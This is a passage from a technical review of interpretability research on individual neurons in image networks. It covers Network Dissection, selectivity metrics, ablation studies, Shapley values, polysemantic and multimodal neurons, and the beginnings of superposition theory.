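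For each neuron k, the procedure starts by running every image through the network and recording the neuron's map of activations. It then finds the threshold T_k that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x) for image x. Finally it compares this mask with L_c(x), the pixels that carry the label for concept c:

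IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

This ratio, called intersection over union, divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest ratio. They summarised a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which counts the different concepts with at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors count as one.

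The cut-off is lenient. If a neuron's mask and a concept's mask each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight (8/192 = 0.042). But the cut-off is still well above chance, since two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have a ratio of about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The fixed threshold also limits the maximum score. A neuron marks only about 0.5% of positions, so its ratio for a concept that fills 5% of the pixels can't exceed about 0.1, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

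To check the labels, the team used an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People had already described its neurons, and for some of them other people had confirmed the description. Raters then saw 15 images with each such neuron's most active regions highlighted and judged whether the automatic label fitted most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the study, breaks the human descriptions down by type:

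| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Neurons people could describe | Colours or textures | Objects or parts | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 122 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 144 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 130 | 71% | 91% |

The remaining descriptions named materials and scenes. Most neurons in the early layers respond to colours or textures, while about half of those in the last layer respond to objects or their parts. The automatic labels are least reliable in the early layers, where Broden has no terms for many of the patterns that people described.

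The number of unique detectors also varied with architecture. Among networks trained for the same tasks, ResNet had the most in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes again had more than networks trained on objects. The ranking partly reflects layer size, since VGG had the most detectors per neuron. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced detectors for many more concepts but changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more.

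A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its neurons detect a recognisable concept. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of such neurons. The training task matters more. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs developed almost no colour neurons, presumably because its input had no colour to detect. When an object network was retrained on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concept, and one of the others switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls.

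### What a rotation destroys

Because the cut-off is low and each neuron gets the best of more than a thousand labels, a count of detectors means little on its own. For comparison, Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's axes. Let f(x) be the list of 256 activations at one position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and let Q be a random rotation of 256-dimensional space. Each number in Qf(x) is a weighted sum of all 256 activations. The rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, the modified version g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) first undoes the rotation, so it gives exactly the same answers as before.

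After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The number fell steadily as the rotation grew from partial to full. For the journal version, the team repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found fewer unique detectors in both. They also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations without undoing the rotation first. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene network with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones.

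These results answer part of Szegedy and colleagues' finding about random directions. Random directions can have coherent top images. In one rotated layer, the direction that best matched "head" had very consistent top images, but it matched heads across the whole Broden dataset less well than the best single neuron did. Neurons are still special, at least for concepts that people have named, because they match many more of these concepts than random directions do.

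However, a random direction is a weak baseline, because it mixes 256 neurons without regard to what each responds to and so would probably blur whatever they represent. The rotation test shows that neurons match concepts better than typical directions do, but a direction chosen to fit a concept might still match it much better than any neuron.

### Several neurons against the best one

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such directions. For each concept they learned a weight w_k for every neuron in a layer and marked out the concept with

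M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]).

The bracketed term is 1 where neuron k exceeds its Network Dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half. For each of 682 concepts with outlines, Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights and chose the best single neuron on one set of images, then compared the weighted combination with that neuron on another set. In a second task, which covered 1,189 concepts, they trained classifiers to tell whether an image contained the concept.

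In networks trained with labels, the combinations performed two to four times as well as the best single neuron. In networks trained without labels, on tasks such as tracking objects in video, they performed five to six times as well. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 76% of concepts when marking regions and for 88% when classifying images. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training examples or very small objects.

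Some advantage for combinations was inevitable, because a single neuron is a combination in which every other weight is zero. The fixed threshold also inflates the advantage in marking regions, because one neuron can mark only 0.5% of positions on average, while a combination can join the patches that several neurons mark on different parts of a dog. Still, in many pictures of dogs the best single neuron missed the dog entirely, which is a more serious weakness than an incomplete outline. This often happened because its activation never reached the threshold.

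A combination didn't need to include every neuron in the layer. Performance at marking a concept's region of an image peaked at about eight neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 50 neurons for most kinds of concept and about 15 for scenes.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that many concepts shared a best neuron. One neuron in the last layer responded to the torsos of farm animals and helped represent sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were 682 concepts and only 256 neurons, an average of 2.7 concepts per neuron. But the sharing was uneven, since a substantial portion of neurons were not the best for any concept.

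The results of the two approaches are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. For 82% of concepts in the last layer, the neurons that marked out a concept well on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. Related concepts had similar weights. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the weights for dogs scored 0.81 with those for cats and 0.73 with those for horses. So a neuron that Network Dissection labels "dog" often contributes heavily to a pattern for dogs that overlaps with the patterns for similar animals.

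### How one neuron gets very different scores

Other measures ignore outlines and compare a neuron's responses to whole images from different classes. Class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, is

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other images. It is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the neuron responds only to the preferred class.

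The remaining measures come from signal detection theory. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of a class's images that activate the neuron above a given threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that belong to the class. Zhou and colleagues took only the top 60 images, which amounts to setting a very high threshold. The strictest standard is localist selectivity, which requires every image in the class to activate the neuron more than any image outside it.

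Suppose a network processes 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. For one neuron, the activation is 10 for 40 of the 50 dog images and for 1% of the 49,950 other images, and 0 for the rest. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Its average activation is 8 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else, so its class selectivity is 7.9/8.1, or about 0.975. But 1% of 49,950 is about 500, so only 40 of the roughly 540 images that activate the neuron, or 7.4%, show dogs.

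These figures are consistent because precision depends on how common the class is, while the hit and false-alarm rates do not, as with the face neuron that Le and colleagues found. If one image in 1,000 showed a dog, the dog neuron's false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.08% for dogs to make up most of the images that activate it.

In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) constructed artificial cases in which class selectivity gives badly misleading scores. The table below adapts two of these cases to the same 50,000 images and compares them with the dog neuron.

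| | The dog neuron above | 10 for one dog image, 0 for all others | 11 for every dog image, 10 for all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 2% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Informedness | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Localist | No | No | Yes |

The threshold for the third neuron is 10.5. Class selectivity ranks the three neurons in the opposite order to informedness. It gives a perfect score to a neuron that misses 49 of 50 dogs, and a score near zero to one that separates dogs from everything else without error.

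A neuron can have high precision among its top 60 images while missing most of its class, as the butterfly neuron in AlexNet did. Precision can also be misleadingly low if the class is small. If the dog neuron responded with 11 instead of 10 to its 40 dogs, a threshold of 10.5 would pick out 80% of dogs with no false alarms. But its top 60 images would include 20 that were not dogs, for a precision of 67%, below the 75% standard that Zhou and colleagues set.

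In the last hidden layer of AlexNet, class selectivity averaged 0.848 for a neuron's preferred class and 0.831 for its second-best class, so a high score rarely meant that a neuron preferred one class to all others. One neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most was orangutans, accounting for 14 of them.

Researchers who compare networks with the brain use related measures. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* counts a neuron as face-selective if an index of the same form as class selectivity exceeds one third, so its average response to faces must be more than twice its average response to objects. Other studies also account for how much responses vary within a category. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*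 (2025) uses d′, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) requires a neuron to respond more strongly to its preferred category than to each of the others in separate statistical tests. With hundreds of images per category, however, a neuron can pass such a test even if its responses to the two categories overlap substantially.

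### The case against object detectors

Gale and colleagues published the fullest comparison of these measures in 2020. They recorded AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, and 2,738 and 2,239 neurons in the two hidden layers above it, which have 4,096 neurons each.

Many neurons looked highly selective by the popular measures. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. No neuron in any of the three layers was localist, which was the strictest standard. The team also used a graded version of this standard, measuring what share of a class's images activated a neuron more strongly than any image from another class. The highest share was 8%, for a neuron that preferred monarch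 butterflies. That neuron had a class selectivity of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97.

The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, also preferred monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above its best threshold were "false alarms", and that the figure was at least 96% for every neuron they examined. The 99% must be a share of the images above the threshold rather than a false-alarm rate, because an informedness of 0.91 requires a hit rate of at least 91% and a false-alarm rate of at most 9%. Even as a share, 99% is slightly too high. Nine per cent of the other images is about 65,000, against at most 1,241 monarchs, so the share can be at most about 98%. The neuron separates monarchs from other pictures well, but monarchs are so rare that other pictures still outnumber them above the threshold.

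The team also generated artificial images that strongly activated each neuron and asked volunteers whether a set of 100 such images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of the output neurons, but for only 4.3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first hidden layer above it. When volunteers named an object in the images for those two layers, it usually differed from the class of the photograph that activated the neuron most.

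To find out whether newer networks were different, Gale and colleagues took the neurons that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and tested them on ImageNet's three classes of bus:

| Network and training | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Class selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
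| GoogLeNet, scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, all three neurons responded three to ten times as strongly to buses as to other images. But none reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues had required, and the first had no buses among its top images. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

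The evidence rules out grandmother cells among the AlexNet neurons examined, but the broader conclusion depends on what counts as a detector. The paper acknowledges that this is partly a matter of terminology and suggests that a detector might need more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition is very demanding when a class makes up one image in 1,000, as the dog example shows.

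AlexNet's output neurons also score low on the strictest measures, although training assigns each of them to a single class. In the 2019 study, the goldfinch neuron was one of the most selective, but only 8.4% of goldfinch images activated it more strongly than any image of another class did. That was about the same as for the best hidden neuron. The figure rose to 95.2% after the final step, which converts the outputs into probabilities. A low score on such a measure therefore can't show that a hidden neuron has nothing to do with its class.

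The choice of classes also affects how good a detector a neuron appears to be. ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds. A hidden neuron that responded to every dog and to nothing else would score very poorly as a detector of any one breed, since about 99% of the images that activated it would show other breeds. Volunteers described the generated images for one neuron in the last convolutional layer as "dogs", while the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. Testing neurons against single ImageNet classes would miss a good detector of a broader category such as dogs. This doesn't explain the poor results for buses, because that test combined the three bus classes.

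### Evidence short of detection

A neuron can be useful to a network without being a reliable detector. The dog neuron in the worked example is 80 times as likely to respond to a dog as to another image. When it responds, the odds of a dog rise from 1 to 999 to 80 to 999, a probability of 7.4%. If a second neuron is equally informative and makes its errors independently, the odds when both respond are 6,400 to 999, a probability of 86%. With a third such neuron, the probability is 99.8%. A later layer that adds up evidence from many neurons can therefore identify dogs accurately even though no single neuron can. This fits the gains that Fong and Vedaldi found from combining neurons. But real neurons in the same layer often make the same mistakes, so each additional one usually contributes less than in this example.

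The best-documented example of such a neuron is one in VGG-16 that responds to aeroplanes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes how it emerged when the network was trained to classify scenes, with no label for aeroplanes. Its overlap with aeroplane outlines was only 9%, but a threshold on its activation separated two aeroplane classes from all the others in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, on photographs the network had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane images correctly identified and the share of other images correctly rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

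That result corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, below that of the best monarch neuron in AlexNet. If the neuron had the same error rate for aeroplanes as for other things, and all classes were the same size, only about 1.2% of the images above its threshold would show aeroplanes. By the standard that Gale and colleagues propose, it is not an aeroplane detector. But it is about six times as likely to exceed its threshold for an aeroplane as for something else, so exceeding the threshold is useful evidence that an image shows an aeroplane.

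Some neurons carry systematic information that object labels would not reveal. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet 362 simple white shapes that physiologists had used to study V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. They fitted each neuron's responses with a model of tuning to a particular curvature at a particular position on the shape's outline. One neuron in the second convolutional layer responded most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left, and the fitted model's predictions correlated with its responses at 0.78. In an untrained network, only 14% of neurons had a correlation above 0.5, and none matched the best in the trained network. A neuron tuned to curvature in this way would score poorly on every measure based on object classes, and Network Dissection has no label for the feature it responds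 to.

A neuron needs to meet a much lower standard to provide usable evidence about a concept than to be a detector for it. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that some neurons respond selectively to faces even in untrained networks. A classifier that used just one of these neurons distinguished faces from other objects better than one trained on shuffled responses, while a classifier that used a non-selective neuron did not. A neuron can therefore provide evidence about a concept even if its selectivity did not come from training and no later layer uses that evidence.

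## Removing neurons from image networks, 2018 to 2020

A neuron's responses depend on its incoming weights, but its effect on the network's answer also depends on its outgoing weights. A neuron that responds to dogs could count as evidence for "dog" or against "cat", or have almost no effect because its outgoing weights are close to zero. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that in ResNet-50, where activations are never negative, a highly active channel can still count against the answer the network gives.

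Ablation measures this effect directly. The experimenter fixes a neuron's activation at the same value for every input, leaves the weights unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs. In a convolutional network, this usually means fixing a whole channel.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Researchers usually replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input chosen at random. All three remove the neuron's information about the current input, but they can do different amounts of damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates this damage into "deletion", the loss of information, and "spoofing", the harm done when the replacement value gives later layers false information.

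Suppose a neuron always outputs between 9 and 11, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts 10 and uses the difference. Setting the first neuron to zero deletes the information in that difference, but it also makes the difference −10, a value that never occurred in training. The network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Setting the neuron to its average of 10 avoids this. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that replacing a value with its average, or with the value from another input, deletes only what varies across inputs and keeps what is constant.

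The average can be unnatural too. A neuron that outputs 10 for 1% of images and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, a value it never takes, and zero is its normal state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours using the neuron's values on other inputs because each of them occurs naturally. But a natural value can form an unnatural combination with the values of the neurons around it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r, combining the first neuron's value at the rightmost point with the second's at the topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc.

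Spoofing can account for most of the measured damage. For each component of a small language model, Li and Janson searched for the constant output that did the least damage to performance on one task. For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as setting the output to zero, 33% as much as using its average and 18% as much as using its value from another input. The components were much larger than single neurons, so the percentages may not apply to image networks.

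The early image studies used different values to replace a removed neuron's activity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used zero after finding it significantly less damaging than the average in networks that classify small photographs. This may be because many channels are inactive for most images. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the average to preserve the typical strength of the signal a layer passes on.

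### True labels, shuffled labels and selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues first tested whether memorising training data changes how much accuracy a network loses when neurons are removed. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. For some copies they shuffled some or all of the labels, so a frog might be labelled "truck" and the network could get it right only by memorising the picture. They then switched off increasing numbers of neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

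All the networks started near 100% accuracy and fell to chance as neurons were removed, but those trained on shuffled labels deteriorated sooner. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to damage a part the network uses. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five most accurate on new images also withstood removals better than the five least accurate.

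Morcos and colleagues next compared each neuron's class selectivity with the damage from removing it. If the networks relied mainly on selective neurons, removing those neurons should do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying networks through them could be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that selectivity for other features might behave differently.

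*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirms that selectivity is a poor guide to importance across layers, but also reports that typical selectivity differs greatly from layer to layer. When growing numbers of neurons were removed within one layer at a time, the paper found a positive correlation between selectivity and performance, which combining layers obscures.

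### How an average hides the loss of a class

Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect the loss of a specialised neuron. Suppose a network sorts 50,000 test images into 1,000 classes of 50 and gets 40 right in each, an accuracy of 80%. One neuron is essential for recognising goldfinches and does nothing else. Removing it reduces accuracy on goldfinches from 80% to zero, but overall accuracy only to 79.92%, because 40 more images are misclassified. Removing an unselective neuron, so that one more image in every class is misclassified, reduces overall accuracy to 78%. By that measure the unselective neuron is 25 times as important, although accuracy on each class falls by only two percentage points without it. If the network had been mistaking 40 images of other birds for goldfinches and now gets them right, removing the goldfinch neuron has no effect on overall accuracy.

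Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single neuron can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. An average fall of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but removing any one of them never lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

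With only 200 test images per class, the worst of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the same measurement for random directions by rotating the layer's axes, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Removing a neuron lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so the specialisation is to some extent a property of the neurons rather than of the test.

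The more selective a neuron was, the less its removal affected overall accuracy and the more it affected the class whose accuracy fell most. Given a neuron's selectivity for every class, a simple classifier identified that class 38% of the time in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a blind guess. The measurements of Morcos and colleagues are therefore sound, but a small effect on average accuracy is weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

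Training also affects how much a network depends on any one neuron. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the channels in the last convolutional layer at each training step. Removing a single neuron then did much less harm to the class it affected most, and far fewer neurons in that layer matched a nameable concept.

### Training networks to be less selective

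These experiments show that trained networks use selective neurons, which leaves open whether networks need them. Removal after training can't settle that, because training has fitted all the other weights to a network that contains the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed what the network learned, by training it to minimise

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity.

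The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, where each neuron must favour one class. A negative α lowers selectivity and a positive α raises it. This tests whether selectivity is necessary better than removing neurons does, because the network can learn another solution from the start of training, and because the pressure applies to all neurons at once, so duplicate selective neurons can't take over from those that lose their selectivity.

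| Network and task | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200 classes | From 0.35 down to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | From 0.35 down to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet18, 200 classes | Pushed up strongly | Fell to about 25% |
| ResNet20, 10 classes | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, 10 classes | Cut by a factor of about 20 | About 2 points lower |
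| Network like VGG-16, 10 classes | Cut by a factor of 10 | About 1 point lower |

In ResNet18, even the weakest pressure toward higher selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy. This shows that raising selectivity above its normal level doesn't help, but the normal level may still be harmless, because any strong extra training objective can interfere with learning to classify.

A network might also become less selective in single neurons, as the penalty requires, while staying selective in weighted sums of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums, along perpendicular directions, with the highest selectivity. Even these sums became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Much of the class information in those two layers may therefore have shifted from single neurons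 to combinations of neurons.

The experiment provides less evidence about object neurons than about class neurons. In a scene network, a bed neuron responds to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it is only modestly selective for any one class. A network trained with the penalty on class selectivity could therefore still have bed neurons.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that selectivity in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 rises sharply during the first pass through the training images and then falls back. Suppressing it in those layers from the start of training lowered the final accuracy significantly, but suppressing it only after the first pass had little effect. Selective neurons in these layers may therefore help a network to learn and become largely dispensable afterwards. In the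 last group of layers, however, throughout training, removing the most selective neurons did more harm than removing random ones.

### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

If removing one neuron can severely impair a network's ability to recognise a class, a small group might account for nearly all of that ability. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tests this on a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The researchers ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images. They then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on other images. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

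| Neurons set to zero | Balanced accuracy, ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resort images, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's top 20 neurons left a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

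The scenes share neurons, since 365 sets of 20 drawn from 512 neurons put each neuron in about 14 sets on average. The drop in overall accuracy also suggests sharing. A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 scenes is a total of about 256 points, of which ski resorts account for only about 56 and other scenes for the rest. The neurons that mattered to many scenes also matched nameable concepts better than those that mattered to one scene or none. These results fit a distributed code for scenes, built from neurons that respond to objects.

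In ResNet-50, a newer network, Melander and colleagues also found that disabling recognition of a class generally took fewer channels when they chose the channels by their contributions to the output rather than by their activations. Removing 2% of a layer's channels nearly eliminated the network's recognition of black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also describes removing neurons from an image generator to test whether they are needed, and switching them on to see what they can produce. The generator is a network that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. Its neurons act before the picture exists, so a "tree neuron" there can't be detecting a tree. Setting the 20 neurons that best matched trees to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings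 stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Setting 20 door neurons to a high value at one place in the picture added a door if that place was on a building, especially over a window. The door's size and style suited the building. The same change added almost no doors in the sky or on a tree. These neurons therefore help to cause doors, but their effect depends on the activity around them. Almost half of the tree pixels remained after the 20 tree neurons were removed, so those neurons were not the only source of trees.

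### What a copy can hide

Removing neurons one at a time misses anything that two neurons do equally well. Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% if either of two neurons is present and 40% if both are missing. Removing either one alone costs nothing, although together they are worth 40 points. Ghorbani and Zou addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. For neuron i in a network of n neurons it is

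φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over every group of the other neurons, |S| is the number of neurons in the group, V(S) is the accuracy with only that group intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. In the example, adding a neuron gains 40 points when the other is missing and nothing when it is present, so each neuron gets 20.

A large network has too many groups to test, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 17,216 channels, removing the ten channels with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels did not change accuracy. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on a few neurons and little on most of the others. Many of the most valuable channels are in early layers, where they respond to simple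 properties that many classes share, such as colour and texture.

Neurons in large networks often duplicate one another. *Frivolous Units* (2019) reports that wide image networks develop both neurons that can be removed without harm and neurons whose activity largely duplicates that of others. A neuron may therefore carry information even if removing it has little effect, because other neurons may carry the same information.

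Removing a neuron can have a large effect even when another neuron carries the same information. Suppose two neurons each output 10 for a dog and 0 for anything else, and a later neuron adds their outputs and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Removing either neuron changes nothing if the threshold is 5, but if it is 15, the later neuron stops responding to dogs, even though the remaining neuron still distinguishes dogs perfectly from everything else. *Shannon observables* (2025) makes the general point that a trained network's fixed weights may be unable to use a copy of the information that an ideal decoder could use.

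The same caution applies to the monkey recordings that Thomas and French discuss. The classifier could do without the selective neurons, but they may have carried information about trees that the remaining neurons also carried.

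## Neurons with several meanings and the theory of superposition, 2020 to 2026

Scores and removals are easiest to interpret if each neuron responds to one kind of thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curves at a particular angle, and the team reproduced much of their behaviour by setting weights by hand. But neuron 4e:55, in a later layer, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

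Cats' eyes look a little like headlights, so the neuron might respond to a feature that cats and cars share. To check, the team optimised artificial images to excite it. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than something in between, which suggests that the neuron responds to cats and cars separately. The hippocampal cell that fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow would not count as polysemantic, because the two actresses are closely associated. Neuroscientists usually call the broader phenomenon mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

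Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can adjust or interpret one pair separately.

### Neurons for a person's picture and name

A year later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported neurons much like the Halle Berry cell. They studied CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match images from the internet with their captions. In the last convolutional layer of the image network, one neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders, and to pictures of the written word "spider". Another responds to both the television series *Friends* and Jennifer Aniston. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with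 combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each.

The team tested a few neurons across their full range of activation, not just on the images that activated them most. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it at different levels, and a person sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Images of close associates, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly.

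Checking a neuron's whole range of activations can change its description. One neuron that the team associates with East Africa responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflect people's ethnicity. This method still measures precision rather than recall. If the Trump neuron failed to respond to many pictures of Trump, those pictures would be among the huge number of images with activations near zero, and a small sample of those images would rarely include them.

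To estimate how common such neurons are, Goh and colleagues examined 50 from the layer. They judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic, and could not yet interpret the other three. Because the sample was small, the share of interpretable neurons in the layer could be from 64% to 88%. They made these judgements themselves. They had the impression that neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but did not report a count for random directions.

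*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports that CLIP has a neuron that responds both to waste containers and to words such as "trash". When the researchers wrote "trash" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, CLIP classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. Written words can therefore override what a photograph shows. However, the writing changes the activity of many neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect passes through the neuron they had found.

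### Two meanings of "distributed"

A code can be called distributed because one feature is spread over many neurons, or because many features share one neuron. Either can happen without the other. Six lamp detectors spread lamps over several neurons, but those neurons need not respond to any other object. Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so the next layer can't distinguish the two from its activation alone. The network also needs other neurons that respond differently to cats and cars.

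If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, features must be spread across neurons, and neurons must be shared between features. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature has its own pair of neurons, with each neuron taking part in three features. This is a simple case of superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have overlapping directions. The scheme works while only one feature is active, but two active features can cause the superposition catastrophe that Bowers and colleagues studied.

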